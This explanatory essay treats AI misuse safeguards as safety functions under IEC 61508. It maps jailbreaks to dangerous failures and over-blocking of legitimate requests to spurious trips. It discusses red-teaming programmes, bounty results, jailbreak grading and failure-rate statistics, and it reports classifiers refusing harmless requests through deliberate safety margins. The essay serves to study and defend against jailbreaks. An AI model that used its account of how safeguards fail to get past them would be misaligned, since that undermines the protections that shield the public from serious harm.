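# Treating AI misuse safeguards as safety functions and jailbreaks as failures

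## Safety functions, misuse safeguards and the change of view

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, meaning the sensors, valves and programs that must act correctly when a machine or plant becomes dangerous. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and the railway, process and machinery industries have since adapted. Misuse safeguards are a newer kind of protection. Companies that offer large AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing a computer virus. The companies also screen what users send and receive, and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past these measures.

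Treating misuse safeguards as safety functions means applying the practices of functional safety to them. The developer specifies what the safeguards must do and how reliably, and counts every successful jailbreak as a failure against that specification. The practical reason for doing this is that a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to help with serious harm once tests find the dangerous ability. From then on, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the claim that the model is fit for release rests on the safeguards.

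### From a pressure vessel to a safety integrity level

Under IEC 61508, an engineer follows a series of steps to get from a piece of equipment to a number. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes these steps for a particle accelerator. A simpler example is a steel vessel of pressurized gas fed by a pump.

The vessel and its pump are the *equipment under control*, which does the useful work and could hurt someone. An ordinary controller adjusts the pump to keep the pressure steady. The standard treats this controller as separate from the equipment, but the analysis has to cover the dangers of both. The *hazard*, or potential source of harm, is the stored pressure, and the hazardous event is a rupture. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

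Suppose, with invented figures, that the controller fails once in ten years and lets the pressure rise towards the bursting point, and that the highest tolerable rate is one rupture in 5,000 years. Then at most one controller fault in 500 may end in a rupture, and this factor of 500 is the *required risk reduction*. The engineers should first try to achieve it by redesigning the vessel, say with thicker walls, and repeating the analysis. If that is not enough, they add a valve that cuts the feed when a sensor reads too high a pressure.

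Each time the pressure passes the limit, it places a *demand* on the valve. The *safety function* is "close the feed within two seconds". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces a technical report by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), repeats the definition from IEC 61508: a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. The *safe state* here is a closed feed and a pressure that no longer rises. The valve is allowed to fail on one demand in 500, a probability of failure on demand of 0.002. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and 0.002 falls into SIL 2. The level also determines how rigorously the engineers must develop and test the function. Carrone explains that every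 safety requirement therefore specifies both what the function must do and the integrity level it must reach.

The valve can fail in two ways. If it stays open when the pressure passes the limit, that is a *dangerous failure*. If it closes at normal pressure, that is a *spurious trip*, which hurts nobody but stops production. Designers usually prefer the spurious trip, so they use power to hold the valve open and a spring to close it. That way, a cut cable shuts off the feed. This design can reduce production, because the plant can run only while the safety system it depends on is working.

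Failures also have two kinds of cause. A *random hardware failure* comes from wear or chance, such as a spring that corrodes and snaps, and engineers can estimate its rate from many identical springs. A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in specification, design or operation, such as a trip pressure set too high. It recurs whenever the same conditions do, and only a change to the design or procedure removes it. Carrone's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996 about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, one as a backup for the other. A number too large for its format shut down the backup, and 72 milliseconds later the same number shut down the active unit. Duplication guards well against random hardware failures, but it did not prevent this systematic one. Engineers disagree about whether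 a systematic failure can have a probability.

### A harmful answer without a malfunction

If a capable AI model takes the vessel's place, harm can occur without any component breaking or software crashing. A malicious user might ask the model for help with an attack and get a correct, well-organised answer. An analyst who asks only what happens if each part fails will miss this harm, because it comes from the product doing well what its makers built it to do.

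The standards come close to this case without covering it. Risk assessment under IEC 61508 includes the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a product, so an analyst can list the malicious user as a source of danger. However, the forthcoming third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), has requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis, and refers the reader to separate security standards for the rest. ISO 21448 comes closer because it deals with the safety of the intended functionality, including hazards from the performance limits of a system in which nothing has failed. But a model that gives competent help with an attack has not run into a performance limit either.

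The ISO and IEC report comes closest to covering misuse. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a clause on malicious inputs distinguishes those that corrupt the running of the software from those that make an AI model compute an incorrect output while the software runs normally. The clause acknowledges that existing standards and best practice are not enough for the second kind. But it does not describe misuse, in which the output is correct and the wrong person has it. A note to the clause puts the control of malevolent action outside the document's scope.

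### The mapping

The solution is to look for the malfunction in the safeguards instead of the model. Compressed gas is a hazard, but being under pressure doesn't make it faulty, so engineers ask whether the valve works. On this view, a model without its safeguards is likewise dangerous equipment, and only the safeguards can fail.

| Functional safety | Pressure vessel | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | Vessel and pump | The unsafeguarded model |
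| Hazardous event | Rupture | A malicious user gets help that leads to serious harm |
| Demand | Pressure passes the limit | A harmful request, or a defined group of them |
| Safety function | Sensor and valve cut the feed | Refusal training and classifiers withhold the help |
| Safe state | Feed closed | Request refused |
| Dangerous failure | Valve stays open | Jailbreak |
| Spurious trip | Valve shuts at normal pressure | False refusal: the safeguard blocks a legitimate request |
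| Required risk reduction | Factor of 500 | From the unsafeguarded model's risk down to the tolerated level |

A developer can run the model without its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this version, trained to answer every request, the "pre-mitigation" assistant and use it as a baseline. Graders score each answer that a tester extracts from the protected model on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the pre-mitigation answer). A jailbreak can therefore be a partial failure, like a valve that closes halfway.

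The two cases in the last row differ because a vessel's rupture comes entirely from the vessel, whereas a malicious person might have succeeded without the assistant, for example by using a library. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate the risk that would exist if nobody deployed the assistant, and subtract it from the risk that remains with the safeguarded assistant in use. Only the difference, called the *uplift*, counts against the developer's threshold.

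Other rows of the table match less closely than it suggests. Functional safety engineers prefer to keep the protective system separate from the equipment and its ordinary controller. Where they build a safety function into the controller, Carrone notes, special rules apply so that failures of less critical functions do not impair critical ones. A classifier, a separate program that sorts messages into harmful and harmless, can meet that preference, but refusal training adjusts the same network that holds the dangerous knowledge, so the safeguard and the equipment are in effect one system.

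The demands also differ, and this is the most important difference in the table. Gas does not adapt to a valve, but a person who wants a forbidden answer will rephrase the request, try again and read what others have managed. They may find a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets the model to answer any blocked question as if it had no safeguards. What functional safety offers on failure rates was developed for demands that do not search for weak spots.

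### The safeguards, and the argument that holds them together

Clymer and colleagues describe a set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer, chosen because they expect leading AI companies to use something like it:

- *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to turn down requests that a written set of principles prohibits.
- An *input classifier* reads every request, rejects the harmful ones before the model sees them and logs the incident.
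- An *output classifier* reads the request and the answer together, and blocks and logs a harmful answer before it reaches the user.
- *Identity checks*, which banks know as know-your-customer rules, make it hard for someone to open a new account after losing one.
- *Account bans* follow repeated suspicious requests, after a suspension and a warning; in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.
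- A *jailbreak bounty* pays people who report a working jailbreak, and the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for an amateur.
- *Patching* feeds newly found jailbreaks back into the training data of the model and the classifiers, with an update every 24 hours.

Only the refusal training and the two classifiers act on a demand as the valve does. Identity checks and bans mostly reduce the number of demands and make each further attempt harder, much as a better controller reduces how often the valve is needed. The bounty resembles what plant engineers call a proof test, a periodic check for hidden faults. Carrone notes that proof tests can identify such faults but cannot prevent them, and the same is true of a bounty unless somebody patches what it finds. Bans also depend on incidents that the classifiers log, so a jailbreak that the classifiers miss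 won't lead to a ban either. Because the layers are not independent, multiplying their failure rates together would understate the chance that they all fail, as it would have for the two computers on Ariane 5, which shared a software fault.

To argue that their safeguards suffice, rather than just list them, developers have begun to borrow the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not pose a risk of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold, and smaller, testable claims support it. The format suits a field without settled numbers. Carrone warns that even in ordinary functional safety, engineers can follow every process that a high integrity level calls for and still be unable to prove that their software has reached it.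 The evidence only makes them more confident that it has.

### AI in the functional safety standards

None of the standards was written with chatbots in mind, and those on AI are unfinished. The second edition of IEC 61508, published on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still in force. Its software part marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) read this as a practical ban in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, but Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the entry concerns only the use of AI to correct faults in a control system. The third edition is not out. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still lists the document as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date.

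In the meantime the ISO and IEC report, TR 5469, gives guidance and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under the existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep learning models are expected to fall into class II or III, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, so a neural classifier that blocks requests by itself would be class II at best. A draft of the third edition that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment applies to class I directly, but to class II only together with TS 22440, a further document that is to turn the report's guidance into requirements. TS 22440 is also a draft, and the comment period on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. Its first part, according to DIN's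 *Artificial intelligence* project entry, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. An AI classifier that guards an AI model partly fits both categories, because it uses AI to perform a safety function and the system it guards is also AI.

### What the builder of a claim has to settle

Anyone defending a set of safeguards in these terms must first specify which requests the safeguards must block, for whom, and how much leaked help counts as a failure. They must then count the demands on a deployed model, which means deciding whether a user who makes a thousand attempts creates one demand or a thousand. The count gives a failure rate only if jailbreaks behave like random failures, and a jailbreak that works every time until someone fixes it looks much more like a wrong trip setting than a corroded spring. If the rate is doubtful, they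 need another measure, such as the effort a jailbreak takes and the harm it makes possible.

The developer then has to combine the pieces into one argument, which a reviewer will compare with what other developers have published. The reviewer may well ask whether refusing is safe for the user, who may be a doctor or a security engineer with an urgent and legitimate question. After release, each patch alters the safety function, so someone must decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Someone must also decide what to do with a model already in use when a serious jailbreak appears. These safeguards cannot prevent some harm, as when anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's classifiers.

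## Specifying what the safeguard must block and what counts as a failure

A pressure valve gets its trip point before anyone tests it. A developer of AI models may have a usage policy, which tells customers what they must not do, and classifiers, which stop some messages, without ever having written down what the classifiers have to achieve. In February 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a procedure that begins with this missing statement. The institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, asks developers to take five steps:

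1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some keep that person out altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards suffice, for instance from red teams (people engaged to defeat them), fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Third parties should collect this evidence or assess it.
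4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The later steps all depend on the first, since nobody can judge whether evidence is sufficient without knowing what it has to prove.

### From a usage policy to a requirement

AISI's example turns a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Only the requirement can specify a safety function. It moves the obligation from the user to the developer, so when a user breaks the rule by writing ransomware with the model's help, the developer has also failed to meet the requirement.

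A requirement that doesn't say whom the safeguard must stop is too vague to test, because it covers everyone from a teenager to an intelligence service. AISI therefore advises developers to specify the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they are making. Clymer and colleagues do this for their hypothetical developer. Their threat actor is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. They also narrow a broad danger such as cyber offence to one pathway, such as writing a computer virus. Their safety case must then separately defend the assumption that the assistant adds no serious risk through other pathways or by helping more skilled people.

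With an invented time limit and pass mark, the requirement might read: "A novice with an ordinary account and less than $30,000 cannot, within a month, find a technique that gets the model to answer six of these eight questions about virus-writing in at least half the detail that the unsafeguarded model gives." A red team can show this claim to be false. Meeting the requirement gives no assurance about an experienced programmer or a thief who copies the model itself. AISI's procedure leaves the danger of theft to other measures.

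What a safeguard must block also depends on how the model is deployed. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and is limited to a small group of approved cyber defenders. The same answer to the same request can be a jailbreak in Fable 5 and intended behaviour in Mythos 5. For this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on the adequacy of their safeguards separately for each major deployment, rather than once per model.

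### The scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Few developers have published a specification as detailed as the one Anthropic released for Fable 5's cyber classifiers after putting the model back into service in July. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
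| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems); writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw); finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
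| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; log analysis; reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

The prohibited items all offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as methods of evading antivirus software, but prohibits them because attackers use them so often and so effectively.

High-risk dual use is harder to specify, because a consultant with a signed contract and a thief can send the same request. Anthropic distinguishes them by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot reliably determine either from the text of a request, so Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the consultant's request as well.

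Unlike a valve's trip pressure, the line between high-risk and low-risk flaw finding depends on other products on the market. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to allow it to find the rest because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them. When a competitor releases a better model, some flaws therefore move from high-risk to low-risk even though Fable 5 and its classifiers haven't changed. A test result from June may then need regrading in December.

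Some of the lines are also so fine that careful graders could disagree. Debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse engineering it (working out from finished code what it does) is benign. A defender's question about why a captured sample keeps crashing could fall into either category.

Classifiers make mistakes near any line, so Anthropic has them start blocking well before a request becomes clearly harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term *safety margin* for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. An engineer similarly sets a valve to trip at 9 bar when the vessel is safe up to 10. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

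Users notice how broadly the safeguards block. At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying of the model's abilities together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), and passed those requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Because the specification has changed, anyone claiming that the safeguards work has to say which version they mean.

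The margin also makes a false refusal harder to define. When the classifiers stop a harmless scan of a public server, the user loses a legitimate answer, but the safeguard has worked as designed. A developer who publishes a false refusal rate should state whether it includes these blocks.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one just beyond it. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak elicits only one specific kind of harmful behaviour. A *universal* jailbreak elicits a whole class of harmful behaviour with a single technique. Anthropic expects outsiders to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

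A valve that should trip at 9 bar but is still open at 9.3 has missed its setting, though the vessel is not yet in danger. Similarly, a minor jailbreak is a failure against the classifier's setting but not against the requirement to prevent harm. A developer is wise to count both kinds of failure, because a safeguard that misses its setting could later fail to prevent harm.

The severity grade can be disputed. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a technique that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic classed this as minor, partly because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. But the scope it published afterwards puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, so a reviewer going by category alone could have graded that one result more severely. Anthropic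 sells the model and also wrote the specification and assigned the grade, which is a reason AISI insists on third parties.

"Universal" has no fixed meaning either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a red-teamer at AISI, uses it for a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful information over many exchanges with the model, so a single toxic remark does not qualify. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the technique must work on any question, almost without effort, and produce the answer the model would give without restrictions.

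### Three pass marks

Testers need a numerical definition of failure. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, language models listed the key pieces of information in an unsafeguarded model's answer, then counted how many of them a jailbroken answer contained. An answer succeeded if it reached at least half of the unsafeguarded model's score, and a technique that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The researchers paid a bonus for answers that reached 75%, which they called a strong pass, but this did not change the definition.

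The research nonprofit FAR.AI compares models from several companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber. The introduction to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, instead gives the threshold as "at least 75%". According to the interview, an answer counts as a success if it is detailed and on topic.

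Clymer and colleagues keep each answer's grade, from 0 to 1, and leave the pass threshold to a later risk calculation.

Suppose a red team tries two techniques on the same eight questions. Technique A gets two refusals and six answers that each score 60% as high as the unsafeguarded model's. Technique B gets three refusals and five answers as good as the unsafeguarded model's. Graders find all the answers detailed and on topic.

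| Yardstick | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: more than five of eight answers at half the unsafeguarded score | 6 of 8, the safeguard fails | 5 of 8, the safeguard holds |
| FAR.AI: more than three quarters of requests | 75%, the safeguard holds | 62.5%, the safeguard holds |
| The interview's wording: at least 75% | 75%, the safeguard fails | 62.5%, the safeguard holds |
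| Clymer and colleagues: sum of the grades | 3.6 of 8 | 5.0 of 8 |

The developer could report technique A as a serious breach or as no breach from the same answers. Choosing "more than" or "at least" is enough to reverse the verdict. The continuous grade also reverses the order of the two techniques, because it gives more credit for complete answers, while the pass marks count how many answers pass.

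Neither method shows which technique is more dangerous, because a total ignores which questions the model refused. If the eight questions are steps of one process, an attacker with five complete answers may be stuck at the sixth step, while one with six rough answers may be able to fill the gaps from a textbook. Continuous grades keep the information that a pass mark discards, so a developer can apply any threshold afterwards, but a pass mark is easier to announce and compare.

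Cunningham and colleagues' results depend on what counts as a failure. Their headline result is that the red team found no technique against the final system that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unsafeguarded model. But the red team did find one technique that met the mark for a high-risk vulnerability. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and this technique appears to meet that definition.

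Because leaked answers are scored against the unsafeguarded model, a 50% threshold allows more information to leak as models improve. Suppose a leaked answer contains six of the listed pieces of information. If the unsafeguarded model supplies ten, the answer scores 60% and counts as a failure of the safeguard. If a stronger model supplies sixteen, an answer with the same six pieces scores 37.5% and does not count as a failure. A developer who cares about the absolute amount of help therefore needs a second limit that does not change with the model's ability.

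Partial grades are still necessary because many jailbreaks worsen the answers they extract. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Two jailbreak techniques lowered its accuracy to 32.3% and 49%. A test that recorded only whether the model answered would count both techniques equally as complete failures of the safeguard.

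### Harm that was never on the list

All of these measures take the list of harmful requests as given. A *specification failure* occurs when a harmful request is missing from the list or wrongly classed as acceptable, so the safeguard lets it through as designed. An *implementation failure* occurs when the request is on the list but the safeguard fails to block it.

The Fable 5 scope shows where specification failures could arise. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams, solving captchas (tests meant to keep automated programs out) and cryptocurrency wallet theft outside its cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of these requests. If someone used the model to run a scam that no other safeguard covered, the victim would lose money, but the scam would not count as a failure of the cyber classifiers. The August change in biology, in which Anthropic moved a large number of requests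 from blocked to allowed, carries the same kind of risk. If one of those requests helped with a weapon, testing the new classifiers against the new list would not reveal it.

Implementation failures can occur without a cleverly worded prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, and they warn that a configuration error can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. In the vessel example, this is like setting the trip point correctly but wiring the sensor to the wrong terminal.

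The two kinds of failure call for different repairs. If the list of what to block is right but the safeguard misses something on it, developers can retrain a classifier or fix a bug. If the list has a gap, people who understand the threat must rewrite the requirement and draw up new tests. A red team that receives eight prepared questions can discover that the safeguard misses them, but it has no reason to look for a ninth that nobody thought of. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, such a gap would be an error in the claim that the requests represent the chosen pathway or the claim that no other pathway matters. A better red-team score does not make either claim more likely to be true.

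### What no guard can do

Even with a complete list, a flawless classifier may be impossible. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint dated 5 November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove under what conditions a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They treat a policy as a set *B* of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict. They call a guard *sound* if it blocks everything forbidden, *permissive* if it passes everything permitted, and *exact* if it does both. They also assume the model is *full*, meaning every finite text is a possible output.

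Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, which means that some algorithm can correctly determine in finite time whether any given text is forbidden. A developer who has such an algorithm can use it as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. Because the model is full, a search through all prompts and random choices will eventually find a combination that produces the text. The guard's decision on that combination shows whether the text is forbidden, so the search and the guard together form the required algorithm.

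If *B* is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table and get an exact guard, which cannot exist. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A cyber policy that forbids code based on its effects when run is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly judge every program against it. A program might do harm only if a long calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will end. A list of banned phrases is decidable because an algorithm can check any text for them.

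The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and an exact guard for them exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it with reasonable resources. The theorem also counts misjudged texts rather than mistakes per day. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use there is a sound guard that blocks permitted answers as rarely as one likes, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can construct such a guard in every case. An unsound guard may also have a low average error, but this is little evidence that it will stop a jailbreaker, who looks for the forbidden outputs it passes. Their result on harmful instructions concerns an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, and they do not present it as a theorem about human persuasion.

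High-risk dual use poses a simpler problem that no algorithm would solve. The theorem assumes that each text is either forbidden or permitted, but under Fable 5's scope the same exploit code is harmful when a thief has it and legitimate when a consultant does. Until the specification accounts for who is asking, there is no set *B* to enforce, and establishing who is asking is a task for identity checks more than for classifiers.

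Amer and colleagues allow for exact control of models that act on computers. If a developer can name the harmful actions, such as certain commands, and a monitor can see and stop every action, the monitor can enforce the policy perfectly without predicting what a program will do. This does not help when the harm lies in the text that a user takes away. For policies that judge text by its meaning or effect, they recommend that the requirement specify a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

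## Counting demands and estimating a failure rate

Once a developer has defined a failure, someone has to decide how often one may happen. IEC 61508 has two scales for this, which Carrone sets side by side:

| Safety integrity level | Low-demand operation: average probability of failure on demand | High-demand or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
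| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Low demand means at most one demand a year. The gas valve is in this category because its controller fails only about once in ten years. For functions that face more frequent demands or work all the time, the standard uses the hourly scale.

The two scales differ because of what happens between demands. When demands are rare, a valve may be stuck for months before anyone needs it, and a proof test in the meantime can reveal the fault. The relevant measure is therefore the chance that the valve is stuck when a demand arrives. If demands arrive every few minutes, the next one comes before anyone can repair the valve, so accidents happen about as often as the valve breaks.

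A classifier on a popular chatbot receives harmful requests continually, so it formally belongs on the hourly scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send 1,000 harmful requests an hour and the classifier misses one in 10,000. That miss rate is the best value in SIL 3 on the low-demand scale, but it produces one failure every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the maximum hourly rate for SIL 1. To reach even SIL 1 at that volume, the classifier could miss at most one harmful request in 100 million. Carrone's warning about proving that software has reached its level also applies to these hourly rates.

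### One request or one campaign

The calculation above treated every request as a demand and every miss as a dangerous failure. Other choices are just as defensible and give very different rates, as Anthropic's public trial of February 2025 illustrates. For seven days, anyone could try to get a chatbot protected by classifiers to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post on the trial, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

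| Unit | Number of units | Universal jailbreaks per unit | Place in the SIL bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interaction | More than 300,000 | Fewer than 1 in 300,000 | Better than SIL 4 on the low-demand scale |
| One person's campaign | 339 | 1 in 339 | SIL 2 on the low-demand scale |
| Hour of attackers' work | About 3,700 | 1 in 3,700 | None, because the standard counts operating hours |
| Hour of operation | 168 | 1 in 168 | About 600 times too many for SIL 1 |

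All four rows describe the same event. If the developer counts all four people who answered every question, the campaign row drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The number of campaigns is also uncertain. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

Single requests are the easiest unit to count, because a classifier labels each one, but counting them makes the safeguard look more reliable than it is. An attacker who sends a hundred clumsy messages before a good one lowers the measured failure rate, even though the attack succeeded. A harmful aim spread over twenty messages also counts as twenty demands on the classifier but only one on the requirement. Counting conversations solves that problem, but an attacker can still open as many conversations as they like.

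Counting techniques comes closer to how jailbreaks work, since a technique that succeeds today will probably succeed tomorrow. But it is hard to decide when two techniques are the same. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier bounty programme in which participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers kept 85 after removing those that did not apply, attacked the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission. Those reports may contain far fewer than 85 distinct techniques.

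A campaign is everything one attacker does in pursuit of one goal. Counting each campaign as one demand best fits a requirement such as "a novice cannot do this within a month". But campaigns are few and expensive to stage, so the estimated failure rate is imprecise. A sensible developer would state the main claim as a failure rate per campaign for a named kind of attacker, and use the rate per request to notice when a safeguard gets worse.

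### What a clean test supports

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and the safeguard never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so failure rates above 3 in 1,000 are hard to reconcile with the result. Statisticians call 0.003 the 95% upper bound. For any large number *n* of independent trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

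If a safeguard fails on 0.3% of tries, an attacker who makes 500 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. The true failure rate may be much lower, so 78% is the worst case that the test does not rule out, rather than a forecast. But a developer who wants to keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% could rely on the test for only about 17 tries.

A lower failure rate doesn't help much if the attacker has more tries. At a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, ten thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. Automated testing can easily run that many trials, but making them independent is much harder.

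### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. People who want a forbidden answer learn from refusals, so their five-hundredth try is usually better than their first. A failure rate measured on fixed test prompts therefore understates what a persistent attacker can do.

Someone who sends the same blocked text 500 times to a classifier that always reaches the same verdict has made only one independent attempt. The developer's test evidence is weaker for the same reason. A thousand variations on one idea may be worth only a handful of independent trials, and with ten independent trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

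Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose nine attackers in ten never succeed and the tenth succeeds 30 times in 1,000 tries, which makes the average success rate 3 in 1,000. An attacker picked at random then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries, much less than the 78% that the formula gives using the average rate. A skilled attacker is almost certain to succeed, and a hundred attackers will include about ten skilled ones. The average rate therefore overstates the risk from a typical attacker and understates the risk from the skilled attackers the safeguard exists to stop.

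When someone publishes a working technique, other attackers' next attempts also have a high chance of success. Publication can greatly increase the number of harmful answers that follow the first success, but it does not affect how soon that success comes.

The steps of a single project are linked in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues offer a simplified, illustrative model in which an attacker needs detailed answers for a series of steps. The attacker has a 60% chance at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but if one technique works on either all ten or none, the chance is still 60%. A universal jailbreak works on nearly everything, so independence is an optimistic assumption for the defender.

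The developer reduces the risk by banning attackers, which cuts their campaigns short, and by patching techniques that worked before. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public trial, and its automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Both choices made the trial easier than a real attack. But bounty hunters may stop once they have earned their money, and some of the most capable attackers don't take part in bounties.

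### Two red-teaming programmes at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme in which participants attacked a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers invited 405 people and estimate that 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Each participant had to find one technique that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The programme offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total.

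The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into blocks, counted each block in which a participant sent a query, and chose the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants reported. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports may exaggerate, and their headline claim of more than 3,000 hours is based on the low end of the interval.

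No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded model. With no failures in 4,720 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours of attackers' work, or one per 1,100 if the lowest estimate of the hours is right. By definition, the active participants made at least 2,745 queries in total, which gives an upper bound of about one failure in 900 queries. The real number of queries must have been far higher, which would make the bound tighter if the queries were independent.

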